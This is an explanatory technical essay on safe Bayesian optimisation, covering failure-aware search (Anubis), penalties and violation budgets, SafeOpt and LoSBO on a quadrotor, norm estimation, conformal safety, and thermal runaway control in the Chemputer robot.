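Ignoring failures is the worst response. If a failed trial adds nothing to the data, the surrogate model stays the same and the optimiser proposes the same settings again. On four test functions with continuous variables, 63% to 94% of trials failed under a strategy that ignored failures, compared with 28% to 56% under random search.

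A simple remedy, floor padding, is to record each failure as if it had given the worst result seen so far. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe its use in growing films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide. A search of 35 runs produced strained films with the best electrical quality yet reported. Floor padding also had the lowest failure rate on three of the four test functions in *Anubis*. But the invented result also lowers the predictions for neighbouring settings, so the search can miss an optimum close to the failures.

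Anubis, the software, keeps the two questions apart. One Gaussian process predicts the objective from the successful trials. Another learns from successes and failures alike, and the computer squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1 to give p(x), the estimated chance that a trial at setting x will succeed. This second model is a classifier. If α(x) is the ordinary acquisition score, p(x) can enter the decision in three ways:

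- Weighting multiplies the two, giving α(x) × p(x).
- A threshold considers only settings where p(x) is at least t, and picks the one with the highest α(x).
- Interpolation uses (1 − cᵗ) α(x) + cᵗ p(x), where c is the share of trials that have failed so far, so the search becomes more cautious as failures mount.

The parameter t controls how much risk the search takes in the last two rules. Raising it reduces risk when t is a threshold but increases risk in the interpolation formula, because c is below 1 and cᵗ shrinks as t grows. Hickman and colleagues describe the formula's effect the other way round in their text, yet they set t to 1,000 to switch the classifier off.

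### Perovskites and kinase inhibitors

Two benchmarks came from chemistry. The first used a library of 1,276 perovskites, crystals of interest for solar cells, made by combining 11 molecular ions, 29 metals and 4 halogens. An earlier computational study had found 111 of them stable, and seven of those had the right electronic properties. An unstable crystal counted as a failure, and each search ended when it found one of the seven.

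The other library held 270 possible kinase inhibitors, molecules that block an enzyme involved in a form of leukaemia. Chemists had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71. A machine-learning model predicted the remaining results, which make up most of the benchmark. About 21% of the molecules counted as impossible to make, and each search ended when it found the most potent inhibitor.

The table converts the average percentages in *Anubis* into numbers of experiments. The failures are approximate, because they come from multiplying two averages.

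| Strategy | Perovskites tried | Failures | Inhibitors tried | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Ignoring failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Floor padding | 54 | 43 | 32 | 8 |
| Weighting | 64 | 54 | 22 | 6 |
| Threshold of 50% | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Threshold of 80% | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

Ignoring failures worked well on the inhibitors, where most molecules could be made and the software never repeated an entry from the list. Hickman and colleagues conclude that naive strategies can compete when only a small part of the range fails. On the perovskites, where 91% of the options were unstable, using the failures roughly halved the number of trials. Floor padding, which needs no classifier, came within two trials of the 50% threshold. The best strategy, interpolation with t = 2, needed about 50 trials.

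According to the paper, the 50% threshold avoids about 180 failed experiments compared with ignoring failures. That cannot be right for searches of this length, since the strategy that ignored failures had only about 99. The figure appears to come from applying a 14% reduction to the whole library. The averages suggest that the threshold avoided about 60 failures, which is still substantial.

A lower failure rate also doesn't guarantee fewer failures. With the inhibitors, the 80% threshold cut the failure rate from 33% to 20%, but the search took twice as many trials and ended with slightly more failures in total. In a harder version of the task, finding the best trade-offs across three enzymes, the same threshold reduced the total from about 42 to 24. The total matters more for safety, because each failure is another chance of harm.

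### A temperature limit for A, B and C

The weighting rule follows from the definition of expected improvement. Suppose a reaction must not exceed 100 °C. A trial that breaks the limit cannot become the chosen recipe, however high its yield, so its improvement counts as zero. If y is the yield, T is the peak temperature and f is the best yield among the trials that met the limit, the improvement is

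I(x) = max(0, y − f) if T ≤ 100, and 0 otherwise

The computer needs the average of I(x) over all the values of y and T that the models consider possible. If the yield and the temperature are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

weighted EI(x) = EI(x) × P(T ≤ 100) = EI(x) × Φ((100 − μ_T)/σ_T)

Here μ_T and σ_T are the predicted peak temperature and its standard deviation. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces the formula to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998, and lists several researchers, including Gelbart and colleagues, who arrived at it again in 2013 and 2014.

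The three candidates from the earlier example now need a temperature forecast as well as a yield forecast.

| Candidate | Expected improvement (points) | Peak temperature (°C) | Chance of exceeding 100 °C | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.45 | 80 ± 5 | 0.003% | 2.45 |
| B | 3.44 | 90 ± 8 | 11% | 3.08 |
| C | 0.73 | 95 ± 10 | 31% | 0.51 |

B still scores higher, with about an 11% chance of breaking the limit, and would do so until that chance reached about 29%. If its expected improvement were larger, B could score higher at even greater risk, because the formula gives the same score to a certain gain of 1 point and a 10% chance of keeping a gain of 10.

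The search repeats choices like B, so a violation becomes likely even if the risk of a single trial seems acceptable. The chance of at least one violation in 20 independent trials of this kind is 1 − 0.894²⁰, or about 89%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful here. If a reaction gives off heat, the runs that convert the most material may also be the hottest. B's high yields would then tend to occur in runs that violate the constraint, so the product would overstate B's usable gain.

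### Inconvenient or catastrophic

Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and the whole method depends on this assumption. Weighting lowers the score of a risky trial, but the violation itself still counts as zero, as any poor result does in plain expected improvement. This is about right for a wasted vial, since the chemist loses some reagent and a place on the plate, but it leaves out the injury and the wrecked laboratory that result from an explosion.

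The classifier also has to be trained on failures before it can predict them. In the perovskite benchmark, even the more successful strategies failed about 39 times before they found a suitable crystal. That many failures is acceptable when each is a calculation on a computer or a synthesis that leaves a useless powder, but not when the classifier is learning which mixtures explode.

A model can learn a temperature limit more easily than a constraint that returns only pass or fail. A run that peaks at 97 °C shows that the limit is near, and the model can use that reading before anything goes wrong. The classifier in Anubis receives only successes and failures, so it can't learn from near misses. AI agents will often have only pass-or-fail results too. A command that returns an error does little harm, and an agent working in a disposable copy of a system can collect hundreds of these errors.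 But if the first sign of a harmful command is the harm itself, the agent may have no earlier data to learn from.

By default, the weighting and interpolation rules in Anubis treat every chance of success above 50% as 50%, so that the search doesn't stay in a region only because experiments there are likely to succeed. A, B and C are all above 50%, so the computer would halve all three scores and the temperature limit would not affect the choice between them.

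A threshold gives more control. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend weighting where violations are undesirable but not critical, and thresholds where invalid experiments are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. The threshold still has to match the danger. *Anubis* suggests one near 80% for the most inconvenient violations, including the preparation of dangerous substances. An 80% threshold would allow B, but it would also allow a trial with a 20% chance of violation, and 20 such trials would almost certainly include at least one violation. To keep the risk of any violation over 20 trials below 1%, each trial would need a chance of success of about 99.95%. A classifier trained on a few dozen results can hardly distinguish 99.95% from 99%.

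### Heavier penalties and violation budgets

An obvious repair is to charge for violations. If each one costs λ points of yield and p is the chance of staying within the limit, the score becomes

score(x) = EI(x) × p(x) − λ × (1 − p(x))

A scores higher than B once the penalty λ exceeds about 6 points. A much heavier penalty works almost like a threshold on the chance of violation. The best yield so far is 68%, so no trial can improve it by more than 32 points. With λ = 1,000, any candidate with more than a 3.2% chance of violation has a negative score, and operators can program the computer to stop when no candidate scores above zero. But 20 trials at 3.2% would still have a 48% chance of at least one violation. Ruling out every candidate above 0.05% would require a penalty of about 64,000 points.

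Raising λ doesn't correct the probability it multiplies. Suppose the model is overconfident and predicts B's peak temperature as 90 ± 4 °C instead of 90 ± 8 °C. The estimated chance of a violation drops from 11% to 0.6%, and the risk penalty is 17 times smaller for any value of λ. This is one reason to give a reactor physical protection that doesn't rely on the forecast.

Penalties are also hard to set. In reinforcement learning, designers often discourage bad actions by subtracting from the reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that too large a penalty can stop an agent from exploring enough, while one that is too small can lead to hazardous behaviour, and recommends explicit constraints instead. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) adds that an arbitrarily large penalty can make the problem numerically difficult, and favours the smallest sufficient penalty.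 The right size also depends on the units. In an experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to avoid holes, and when the researchers lowered the cost of falling into one, they needed a larger penalty multiplier to get similar results.

A budget limits the total amount of violation instead of penalising each violation separately. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a detailed simulation of a cooling system whose compressor was supposed to stay below 331 K (about 58 °C). Each violation counted against the budget as the square of the excess in degrees, so a budget of 10 covered ten violations of 1 degree or one of just over 3 degrees. Before each trial, the computer checked that the trial was very unlikely to exceed the remaining budget.

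With this budget, the search cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps, compared with the best setting known to be safe at the start. It improved slightly faster than an ordinary constrained search, which exceeded the same budget more than tenfold by running the compressor far too hot in its last few steps. The proof that the search stays within its budget assumes that the surrogate's probabilities are right, a weakness the method shares with penalties.

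A budget for violations makes sense for a compressor because small, brief overheating does it little harm. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) caps the number of failures instead of their total severity, and it explicitly assumes a "non-safety critical scenario". If even one violation is unacceptable, the budget has to be zero. Xu and colleagues note that their problem then resembles safe Bayesian optimisation, in which the computer may choose only from the safe set.

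## Tuning a flying quadrotor without a crash

A quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, can crash within seconds if its control settings are wrong. Anyone tuning one in flight wants every trial to be safe, including the early ones, when the surrogate model has little data. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for this, SafeOpt, which needs a safe starting setting and never leaves the safe set. Sui and colleagues intended it for uses such as medical treatment in which patients must stay comfortable, and they tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

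### Two gains and a one-metre move

Berkenkamp and colleagues flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 under cameras that tracked its position, speed and tilt. Their controller decided how far the drone should tilt along one direction:

tilt = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

Here x is the drone's position, r is the target position and v is the velocity. The gain k₁ determines how strongly the drone leans towards the target, and k₂ how strongly it brakes. A proprietary onboard controller then carried out the tilt command. The researchers had no model of that controller, so they could not calculate the best gains.

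In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the computer scored five seconds of flight. Distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort all lowered the score. The score also served as the safety measure, with a minimum that no flight should fall below. An unstable drone usually scores far worse than a stable one, so the minimum is a rough test of stability.

The floor had to be slightly lower than the score of the starting gains. If it were exactly at that score, there would be no room for error bars, and the search could never add a neighbouring setting. The formula in the paper subtracts 95% of the starting score. Because that score is negative, the formula taken literally puts the starting gains just under the floor. Berkenkamp and colleagues presumably meant to set the floor about 5% below the starting score.

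Each of the two gains could take 100 values between −0.6 and 0.1, giving 10,000 combinations. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. The starting gains, −0.4 and −0.4, gave stable but poor flight, and lowering them further made the drone unstable. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at 0.1 and 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and lost control of the drone on its first flight.

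### How SafeOpt chooses the next flight

For every pair of gains a, the Gaussian process predicts a score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). SafeOpt turns these into two bounds:

upper(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a)

lower(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a)

The multiplier β has the same place in the formula as κ in the upper confidence bound, but here a larger value makes the search more cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2. Before each flight, the computer works out three sets of gains:

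- The safe set S contains all gains for which lower(a) is at or above the floor.
- The possible maximisers M are the gains in S that might turn out to be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound anywhere.
- The possible expanders G are the gains in S that might show other gains to be safe.

To check whether a pair of gains, a, is a possible expander, the computer temporarily adds an invented flight score to the model. This score is upper(a), the best score within the error bars at a. If the recalculated model would let at least one new pair of gains into the safe set, a is a possible expander. The computer then discards the invented score.

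SafeOpt picks the gains in M or G with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds. These are often at the edge of the safe set, so the search tends to move outwards. When the search ends, SafeOpt recommends the safe gains with the highest lower bound.

The original algorithm also used a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast the score can change. Once it knew a lower bound for the setting x, it could declare another setting x′ safe if

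lower(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ floor

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. Berkenkamp and colleagues left this out, because L is one more number that somebody has to supply, and relied on the Gaussian process alone.

They used a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for each gain. With this choice, the correlation between two scores is 0.48 when one gain differs by 0.05, and only 0.14 when it differs by 0.1. A flight therefore provides little information about gains more than a short step away. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise erring towards short length scales, which require extra flights but make the model less likely to miss a sudden drop in the score.

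The drone made 30 flights, and none scored below the floor. The first few tested gains close to the starting ones, later flights tested gains that were further apart as the safe set grew, and the last flights tested gains clustered around the best ones. With the final gains, the drone moved to its target quickly and smoothly, which it had not done with the starting gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues show this improvement as flight paths and give no percentage.

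Thirty clean flights are weak evidence that violations are rare. If each flight had a 5% chance of a violation, 30 flights in a row would still be clean about one time in five. The experiment shows that SafeOpt can make useful progress on a real machine in a small number of trials, but the claim that SafeOpt is safe depends mostly on the mathematics.

A floor on performance is also an imperfect measure of safety. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig point out that a drone with high gains can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot. They extended SafeOpt so that each constraint has its own measurements and error bars. One constraint might limit how close the drone comes to an obstacle.

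### A is allowed, B has to wait

The three candidate reactions from earlier need this extended version because the objective is yield, while the safety limit is a peak temperature of 100 °C. The safe set now depends on the upper end of the temperature forecast.

| Candidate | Peak temperature (°C) | Upper bound at β = 2 (°C) | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ± 5 | 90 | Yes |
| B | 90 ± 8 | 106 | No |
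| C | 95 ± 10 | 115 | No |

SafeOpt runs A, whereas weighting expected improvement by the chance of staying within the limit had favoured B. SafeOpt would exclude B from the next trial however high B's yield might be.

B may become available later if A turns out cooler than expected. Suppose the temperatures of A and B have a correlation of 0.7 in the model, and the thermometer is accurate. If A peaks at 80 °C, the forecast for B narrows to 90 ± 5.7 °C. Its upper bound is then 101.4 °C, so SafeOpt still excludes it. If A peaks at 78 °C, the forecast for B is 87.8 ± 5.7 °C, its upper bound drops to 99.2 °C, and B enters the safe set.

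The calculation depends on the correlation of 0.7, which comes from the kernel. If A and B actually behaved independently, a cool run at A would be no evidence about B, and SafeOpt would have admitted B without good reason.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt keeps all trials in a search within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The probability comes from random noise in the measurements. The true relation between settings and results is fixed, and the guarantee holds for any relation that meets the assumptions.

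The starting settings must really be safe, and the noise must not produce extreme errors too often. The true function must also belong to the family of functions that the kernel can build, and its norm, a measure of size and roughness, must be below a known number B. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give the multiplier that the proof requires:

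β = B + 4σₙ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and γ is the largest amount of information that the trials so far could have provided about the function. A smaller δ requires a larger β, which shrinks the safe set.

A value of 2 does not come from this formula. Even if the Gaussian process is exactly right, a setting whose bound just touches the limit has a 2.3% chance of breaking it, and thirty independent trials at that risk have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most trials in a real search are further inside the limit, but two standard deviations don't guarantee safety over the whole search.

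Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. If another region of gains made the drone much faster, but every route to it led through gains that crash the drone, SafeOpt would never find it, and the user could not tell from the results that it existed. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) mentions a variant that includes a backup controller in its safety mechanism. A backup could make more trials acceptable, but only on a machine where it can take over in time.

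### A norm that nobody can look up

The number B is a ceiling on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the family of functions that a kernel can build. One makes such a function by adding up bumps that all have the kernel's shape, some pointing up and some down:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The coefficients aᵢ are the heights of the bumps and the points xᵢ are their centres. A gentle hill about as wide as the kernel needs one modest bump, so its norm is small. A steep step needs tall neighbouring bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, which makes its norm large.

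The temperature kernel from the first worked example has a length scale of 10 °C. Suppose a function is at the prior mean at one temperature and one prior standard deviation above it at another. Under this kernel, the function's norm is at least 1.26 if the two temperatures are 10 °C apart, and at least 10 if they are 1 °C apart.

These figures are only minimum values for the norm, because the function may vary more sharply between or beyond the two points. Safety requires a maximum. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and concludes that engineers cannot at present use them to derive a maximum from what they normally know about a machine. For example, an engineer may know a motor's top speed or how quickly a vessel heats up, but neither is enough to work out a maximum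 for the norm.

Guessing high for safety can leave SafeOpt with no candidates to test. If the peak temperature had a norm of 10, β would have to be at least 10. A's upper bound would then be 130 °C, and SafeOpt would reject all three candidates. It would reject A at any β above 4.

### The multiplier that people actually use

In practice researchers set β to a constant instead of using the formula. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that use 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none that used a value supported by the theory. Stenger and colleagues found in 2026 that a constant of 2 or 3 was still usual in applications to real machines. They think such searches may be usefully cautious, although the guarantee often no longer applies.

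Fiedler and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With β = 2, the true function fell outside the error bars at some point in about 27% of cases. The rate varied greatly between functions, and the measurements covered only a quarter of the range checked, so many of the misses may have been far from any data.

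They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The final performance in the table is how far the search climbed from the safety limit towards the true maximum. LoSBO, in the last row, is a replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
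|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Violations occurred in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions, compared with an average of 4%. The user of a real machine has to choose β before the first trial, without knowing whether the machine resembles the average function or the worst one. They can't find a good value by trial and error, because the errors would be the accidents that the search is supposed to prevent.

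As the theory predicts, SafeOpt caused no violations when it had the correct norm, although almost a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the assumed norm raised that share to more than two-thirds. A user whose search is stuck will be tempted to lower the assumed norm until the search moves, but can't tell from the table when to stop lowering it.

A wrong kernel can also cause violations when the norm is right. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too long, so it treated the function as smoother than it was. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and 9.43% of runs on the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is far above the 1% they had specified. Stenger and colleagues cite a similar problem outside these simulations, in which a team traced safety violations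 to badly chosen model parameters.

### Limiting how fast the result can change

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. It needs the slope limit L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at x gave the score y, then the true score at another setting x′ is at least y − E − L × d(x, x′). LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set if this value is at or above the floor:

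y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ floor

The proof takes a few lines. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can drop by at most L for each unit of distance. If L and E are correct and the starting settings are safe, every trial is certain to stay within the limit. The Gaussian process still chooses among the safe settings, but a poor model now only makes the search less efficient. The user can adjust β freely, even during the search.

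For an upper limit on temperature, the signs are reversed. Suppose the limit is 100 °C, A peaks at 80 °C, the thermometer is accurate to 1 °C, and the peak rises by at most 3 °C for each degree added to the heating bath. The chemist can then raise the bath by up to (100 − 80 − 1)/3, or about 6.3 degrees. If the true slope were 5 instead of 3, the same step could take the reaction to about 113 °C.

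LoSBO's safety therefore depends on L, but engineers can at least discuss L with each other. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They warn against estimating it from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. In their own tests, they calculated the steepest slope of each function directly and added 10%, but nobody can calculate that slope for an unknown machine. LoSBO's perfect record in the table shows that the method works when L is right, but not how often people would get L right.

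Some systems have no useful slope limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantity that a system multiplies by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the quantity shrinks towards zero, but if it is 1.0001, the quantity grows without limit and is about 22,000 times its original size after 100,000 steps. A slope limit that covers this jump would forbid almost every step in the search. The solvent in the earlier example, which started to decompose at 83 °C, raises the same problem.

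There is no proof that LoSBO explores well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen. Lacking this proof is much less serious than lacking a safety proof, because a search that gets stuck only leaves the machine working as it did before. They also suggest doubling E, because noise can make a safe trial near the limit look like a violation and trigger an emergency stop.

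### Estimating the norm from the data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) kept the norm and tried to estimate it from data. They observed that the norm of the model's predicted curve approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would make the search too risky. Instead, they trained a neural network to predict the true norm and checked its estimate against the norms of random functions that fit the measurements. Their proof covered the estimate but not the safety of the whole search.

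The 2025 version does have a safety proof. After each trial, the computer generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the measurements so far, within the noise. It calculates their norms, sorts them and takes a value near the top of the list as its estimate of the true function's norm. A neural network can raise this estimate but never lower it. As data accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the true one, and the estimate usually becomes tighter.

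Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with known norms, and it was too low for two of them. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the limit when given a norm of 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when given 25. Their own method stayed safe and found the best setting. They also tuned two settings of the controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances upright on a rotating arm, and all 30 trials were safe.

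The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the settings that Tokmak and colleagues chose, the proof gives an 89% chance that a whole search contains no violation. This figure itself holds with only 99% confidence, because the 1,000 random functions may be an unlucky sample. An 11% chance of at least one violation may be tolerable for a laboratory pendulum, but hardly for a drone near people. Users can demand a stronger guarantee, but this makes the search slower.

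The proof also assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from. If a real machine's performance drops abruptly in a way that none of the random functions do, the estimate can be too low, and measurements from the smooth region before the drop may not reveal the error. The method replaces a guess about one number with an assumption about what typical functions look like. That assumption at least responds to data, but trials alone can't confirm it.

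### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues give up the demand for zero violations and, in return, need no assumptions about the shape of the constraint function. The user chooses a tolerated share α of unsafe trials, and the computer adjusts β after each result. It keeps a running total:

new excess = old excess + η × (v − target)

Here v is 1 if the last trial broke the limit and 0 otherwise, and η controls how strongly the computer reacts. The target is a little stricter than α, to leave room for a violation at the end. After a violation, the excess jumps and β rises, so the safe set shrinks. After safe trials, the excess gradually falls and the safe set can grow again. If the excess reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the computer may use only the original starting settings until the excess has fallen.

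The guarantee holds however wrong the Gaussian process is, because those starting settings are always safe and the computer can return to them at any time to stop new violations. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that correct a model's error bars according to how often they have been wrong. The violation budget for the cooling compressor, by contrast, relied on the surrogate's probabilities being right.

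In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues used a badly chosen kernel and allowed violations in up to 15 of the 50 trials (30%). Their method stayed below this rate throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value. SafeOpt, which was meant to avoid all violations, reached 94.5%, and for part of the search more than 30% of its trials were unsafe.

The simplest version requires certainty about whether each trial broke the limit. When the measurements are noisy, the computer counts every result close to the limit as a violation, and the guarantee on the violation rate then holds with a chosen probability. Harm that goes unnoticed or is discovered weeks later would not enter the running total in time, so β would stay too low.

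Tolerating a certain rate of violations makes sense for film recommendations, one of the method's test cases, where Zhang and colleagues counted any film that a user rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. It makes much less sense for a drone, because the rule counts a slight overshoot and a crash as one violation each, and a crash may damage the drone too badly for it to return to the safe starting settings.

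### Which actions are close to a safe one?

All these methods need a safe starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest finding it through simulation or expert knowledge, and for a drone a single pair of gains is enough. Except for the conformal method, their guarantees also depend on a justified idea of which settings are close to each other. The conformal method still needs one to make progress.

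For the drone, closeness between parameter values has a physical meaning. Changing k₁ from −0.40 to −0.41 makes the drone lean 2.5% more for the same distance from its target, so it is reasonable to expect a similar flight.

Some of an AI agent's choices can be tuned like a drone's gains, in small steps from a setting known to be safe. Suppose an agent decides how many requests per second to send to a server, and its operator knows that 10 are safe. Then 11 is a sensible next step, because the server's response time gives a warning before anything fails. An engineer could set a limit on the response time, and SafeOpt or LoSBO could, with few changes, tune the request rate.

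Most commands have no such scale, and commands with similar wording can have different effects. A database command that deletes one customer's records can delete everybody's if the agent leaves out the condition at the end. It makes more sense to compare commands by the number of records they would change, but the safety of the search then depends on the agent predicting that number correctly before it acts.

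Finding a safe starting set may be easier than expanding it. An operator could start an agent with commands that only read files, which are harmless in many systems. But reading a file a thousand times doesn't show what happens when the agent deletes it, and no series of small steps leads from reading to deleting. SafeOpt would therefore restrict the agent to reading, because it would never get evidence that any other command was safe.

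## Keeping a heat-releasing reaction under control

SafeOpt and similar algorithms protect a machine by excluding risky trials before they start. Chemists also use interlocks, which are devices or rules separate from the planner that halt or block an operation when a measurement reaches a limit. Reactions that give off heat are difficult for both methods because they can look normal until shortly before they get out of control.

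### How a reaction runs away

Most reactions go faster as they get hotter. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the mixture warms up, the reaction speeds up, and the heat comes out even faster. Engineers call this thermal runaway. *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors* (Misicko, Herrero and colleagues, 2026) describes deaths and injuries from such accidents in several branches of the chemical industry. Overloaded reactors, poor mixing and cooling failures all make runaway more likely.

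To judge the worst case, a chemist calculates the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm if no heat escaped:

ΔT = (heat of reaction × concentration) / (density × heat capacity)

Suppose the reaction releases 200 kJ per mole, the concentration is 1 mole per litre, and each litre of mixture needs 2 kJ to warm by 1 °C. The temperature rise is 200 × 1 / 2 = 100 °C. A mixture at 60 °C could reach 160 °C, which is above the boiling point of many solvents and may be hot enough to start a second reaction that the formula leaves out.

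The balance between heating and cooling determines whether the mixture gets that far. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C rise, while the heat lost through the wall is proportional to the temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant. If the two are in balance at a gap of 10 °C and the mixture warms by 1 °C, the reaction produces 7% more heat but the wall removes 10% more, so the mixture cools again. If they are in balance at a gap of 20 °C, the same rise makes the wall remove only 5% more, so the mixture keeps warming. The tipping point is a gap of 10/ln 2, or about 14.4 °C. This simplified argument, which ignores the reagents being used up, follows the theory of the chemist Nikolai Semenov.

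The same model shows why runaway is difficult for a method like LoSBO, which relies on a limit to how fast the result can change. If the gap is D °C, warming the coolant by 1 °C warms the mixture by 1/(1 − D/14.4) °C. That is about 1.5 °C for a gap of 5 °C, 3.3 °C for a gap of 10 °C and 34 °C for a gap of 14 °C. A slope limit of 3, as in the earlier example, would be higher than necessary under mild conditions and far too low near the tipping point. Misicko and colleagues use a scaled version of this slope to locate the dangerous region.

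They also point out that data from dangerous conditions are scarce, because running a reactor there is risky. They had 400 experimental cases, so they used established runaway equations to generate 5,000 artificial cases for each of two reactor types. Of the models they trained, a random forest missed the fewest runaways. They could calculate most of the failures they needed because the physics was understood well enough, whereas the classifier in *Anubis* had to learn from real failures.

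### Why a larger vessel is harder to cool

A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface of the vessel. If a vessel keeps its shape and holds ten times as much, its surface area grows only by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.64. The surface area per litre therefore falls by a factor of 10/4.64, or about 2.15. Removing the same heat per litre through the same kind of wall then requires a temperature difference between mixture and coolant about 2.15 times as large.

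The table starts with a 100-millilitre flask that needs a gap of 5 °C and keeps the recipe and the reaction temperature the same.

| Volume | Surface per litre, relative to the flask | Gap needed (°C) | If the mixture warms slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mL | 1 | 5 | It cools again |
| 1 L | 0.46 | 10.8 | It cools again |
| 10 L | 0.22 | 23.2 | It keeps warming |

A recipe can therefore pass two tests and run away in the third, even with the same temperature and ingredients. The optimisers described earlier found their best conditions in small flasks or in wells holding less than a millilitre. Their surrogate models had no variable for volume, so they could not predict such a runaway. Moving a recipe to a larger vessel means leaving the safe set, even if its settings stay the same.

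### A robot that waits for the flask to cool

The Chemputer, a chemistry robot at the University of Glasgow, used to work through its recipes in a fixed order whatever happened in the flask. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (2024), Leonov, Hammer and colleagues added cheap sensors for temperature, colour, acidity and other properties, and recipe steps that depend on the readings.

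The temperature sensor was tested on the oxidation of a thioether, a sulphur compound, with hydrogen peroxide. The reaction gives off a lot of heat, and the published procedure required the mixture to stay below 75 °C. The robot added the peroxide slowly while a probe measured the temperature inside the flask. Whenever the reading rose above a threshold, the software made the robot wait before adding more. The run was a tenfold scale-up, to 25 grams, and the mixture stayed within the limit throughout the addition.

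Waiting works because the pump controls how much reagent is available to react. If the pump stops at temperature T, and no other reaction starts, the temperature can't exceed

T + ΔT × (u + d)

where ΔT is the adiabatic rise for the full amount of reagent, u is the share already in the flask but unreacted, and d is the share that the pump delivers before it stops. Suppose ΔT is 100 °C and the pump stops at 75 °C, after delivering another 1%. If 10% of the reagent is waiting to react, the temperature can reach at most 86 °C, even with no cooling at all. If 40% is waiting, it could reach 116 °C.

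Reagent builds up when the reaction is slow, for example because the flask is too cold. The low temperature looks safe, and a pump set to stop only at high readings keeps adding reagent. A careful chemist would therefore set a minimum temperature for the addition as well as a maximum.

After the addition, the next step was to heat the mixture to 85 °C, during which the probe recorded an uncontrolled release of heat. No rule covered this. The waiting rule applied only to the addition, so the probe was now recording without controlling anything. Leftover peroxide can cause such a release, and so can a second reaction that starts only at higher temperatures. Extending the waiting rule to the heating step would not have helped, because the pump had already finished and there was no addition left to pause. The robot would have needed a different response, such as switching off the heater or cooling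 the flask.

Leonov and colleagues fairly present the discovery as a benefit of monitoring, since chemists can now plan for the surge before they repeat the reaction or scale it up. But the team discovered the surge by running the reaction without protection against it.

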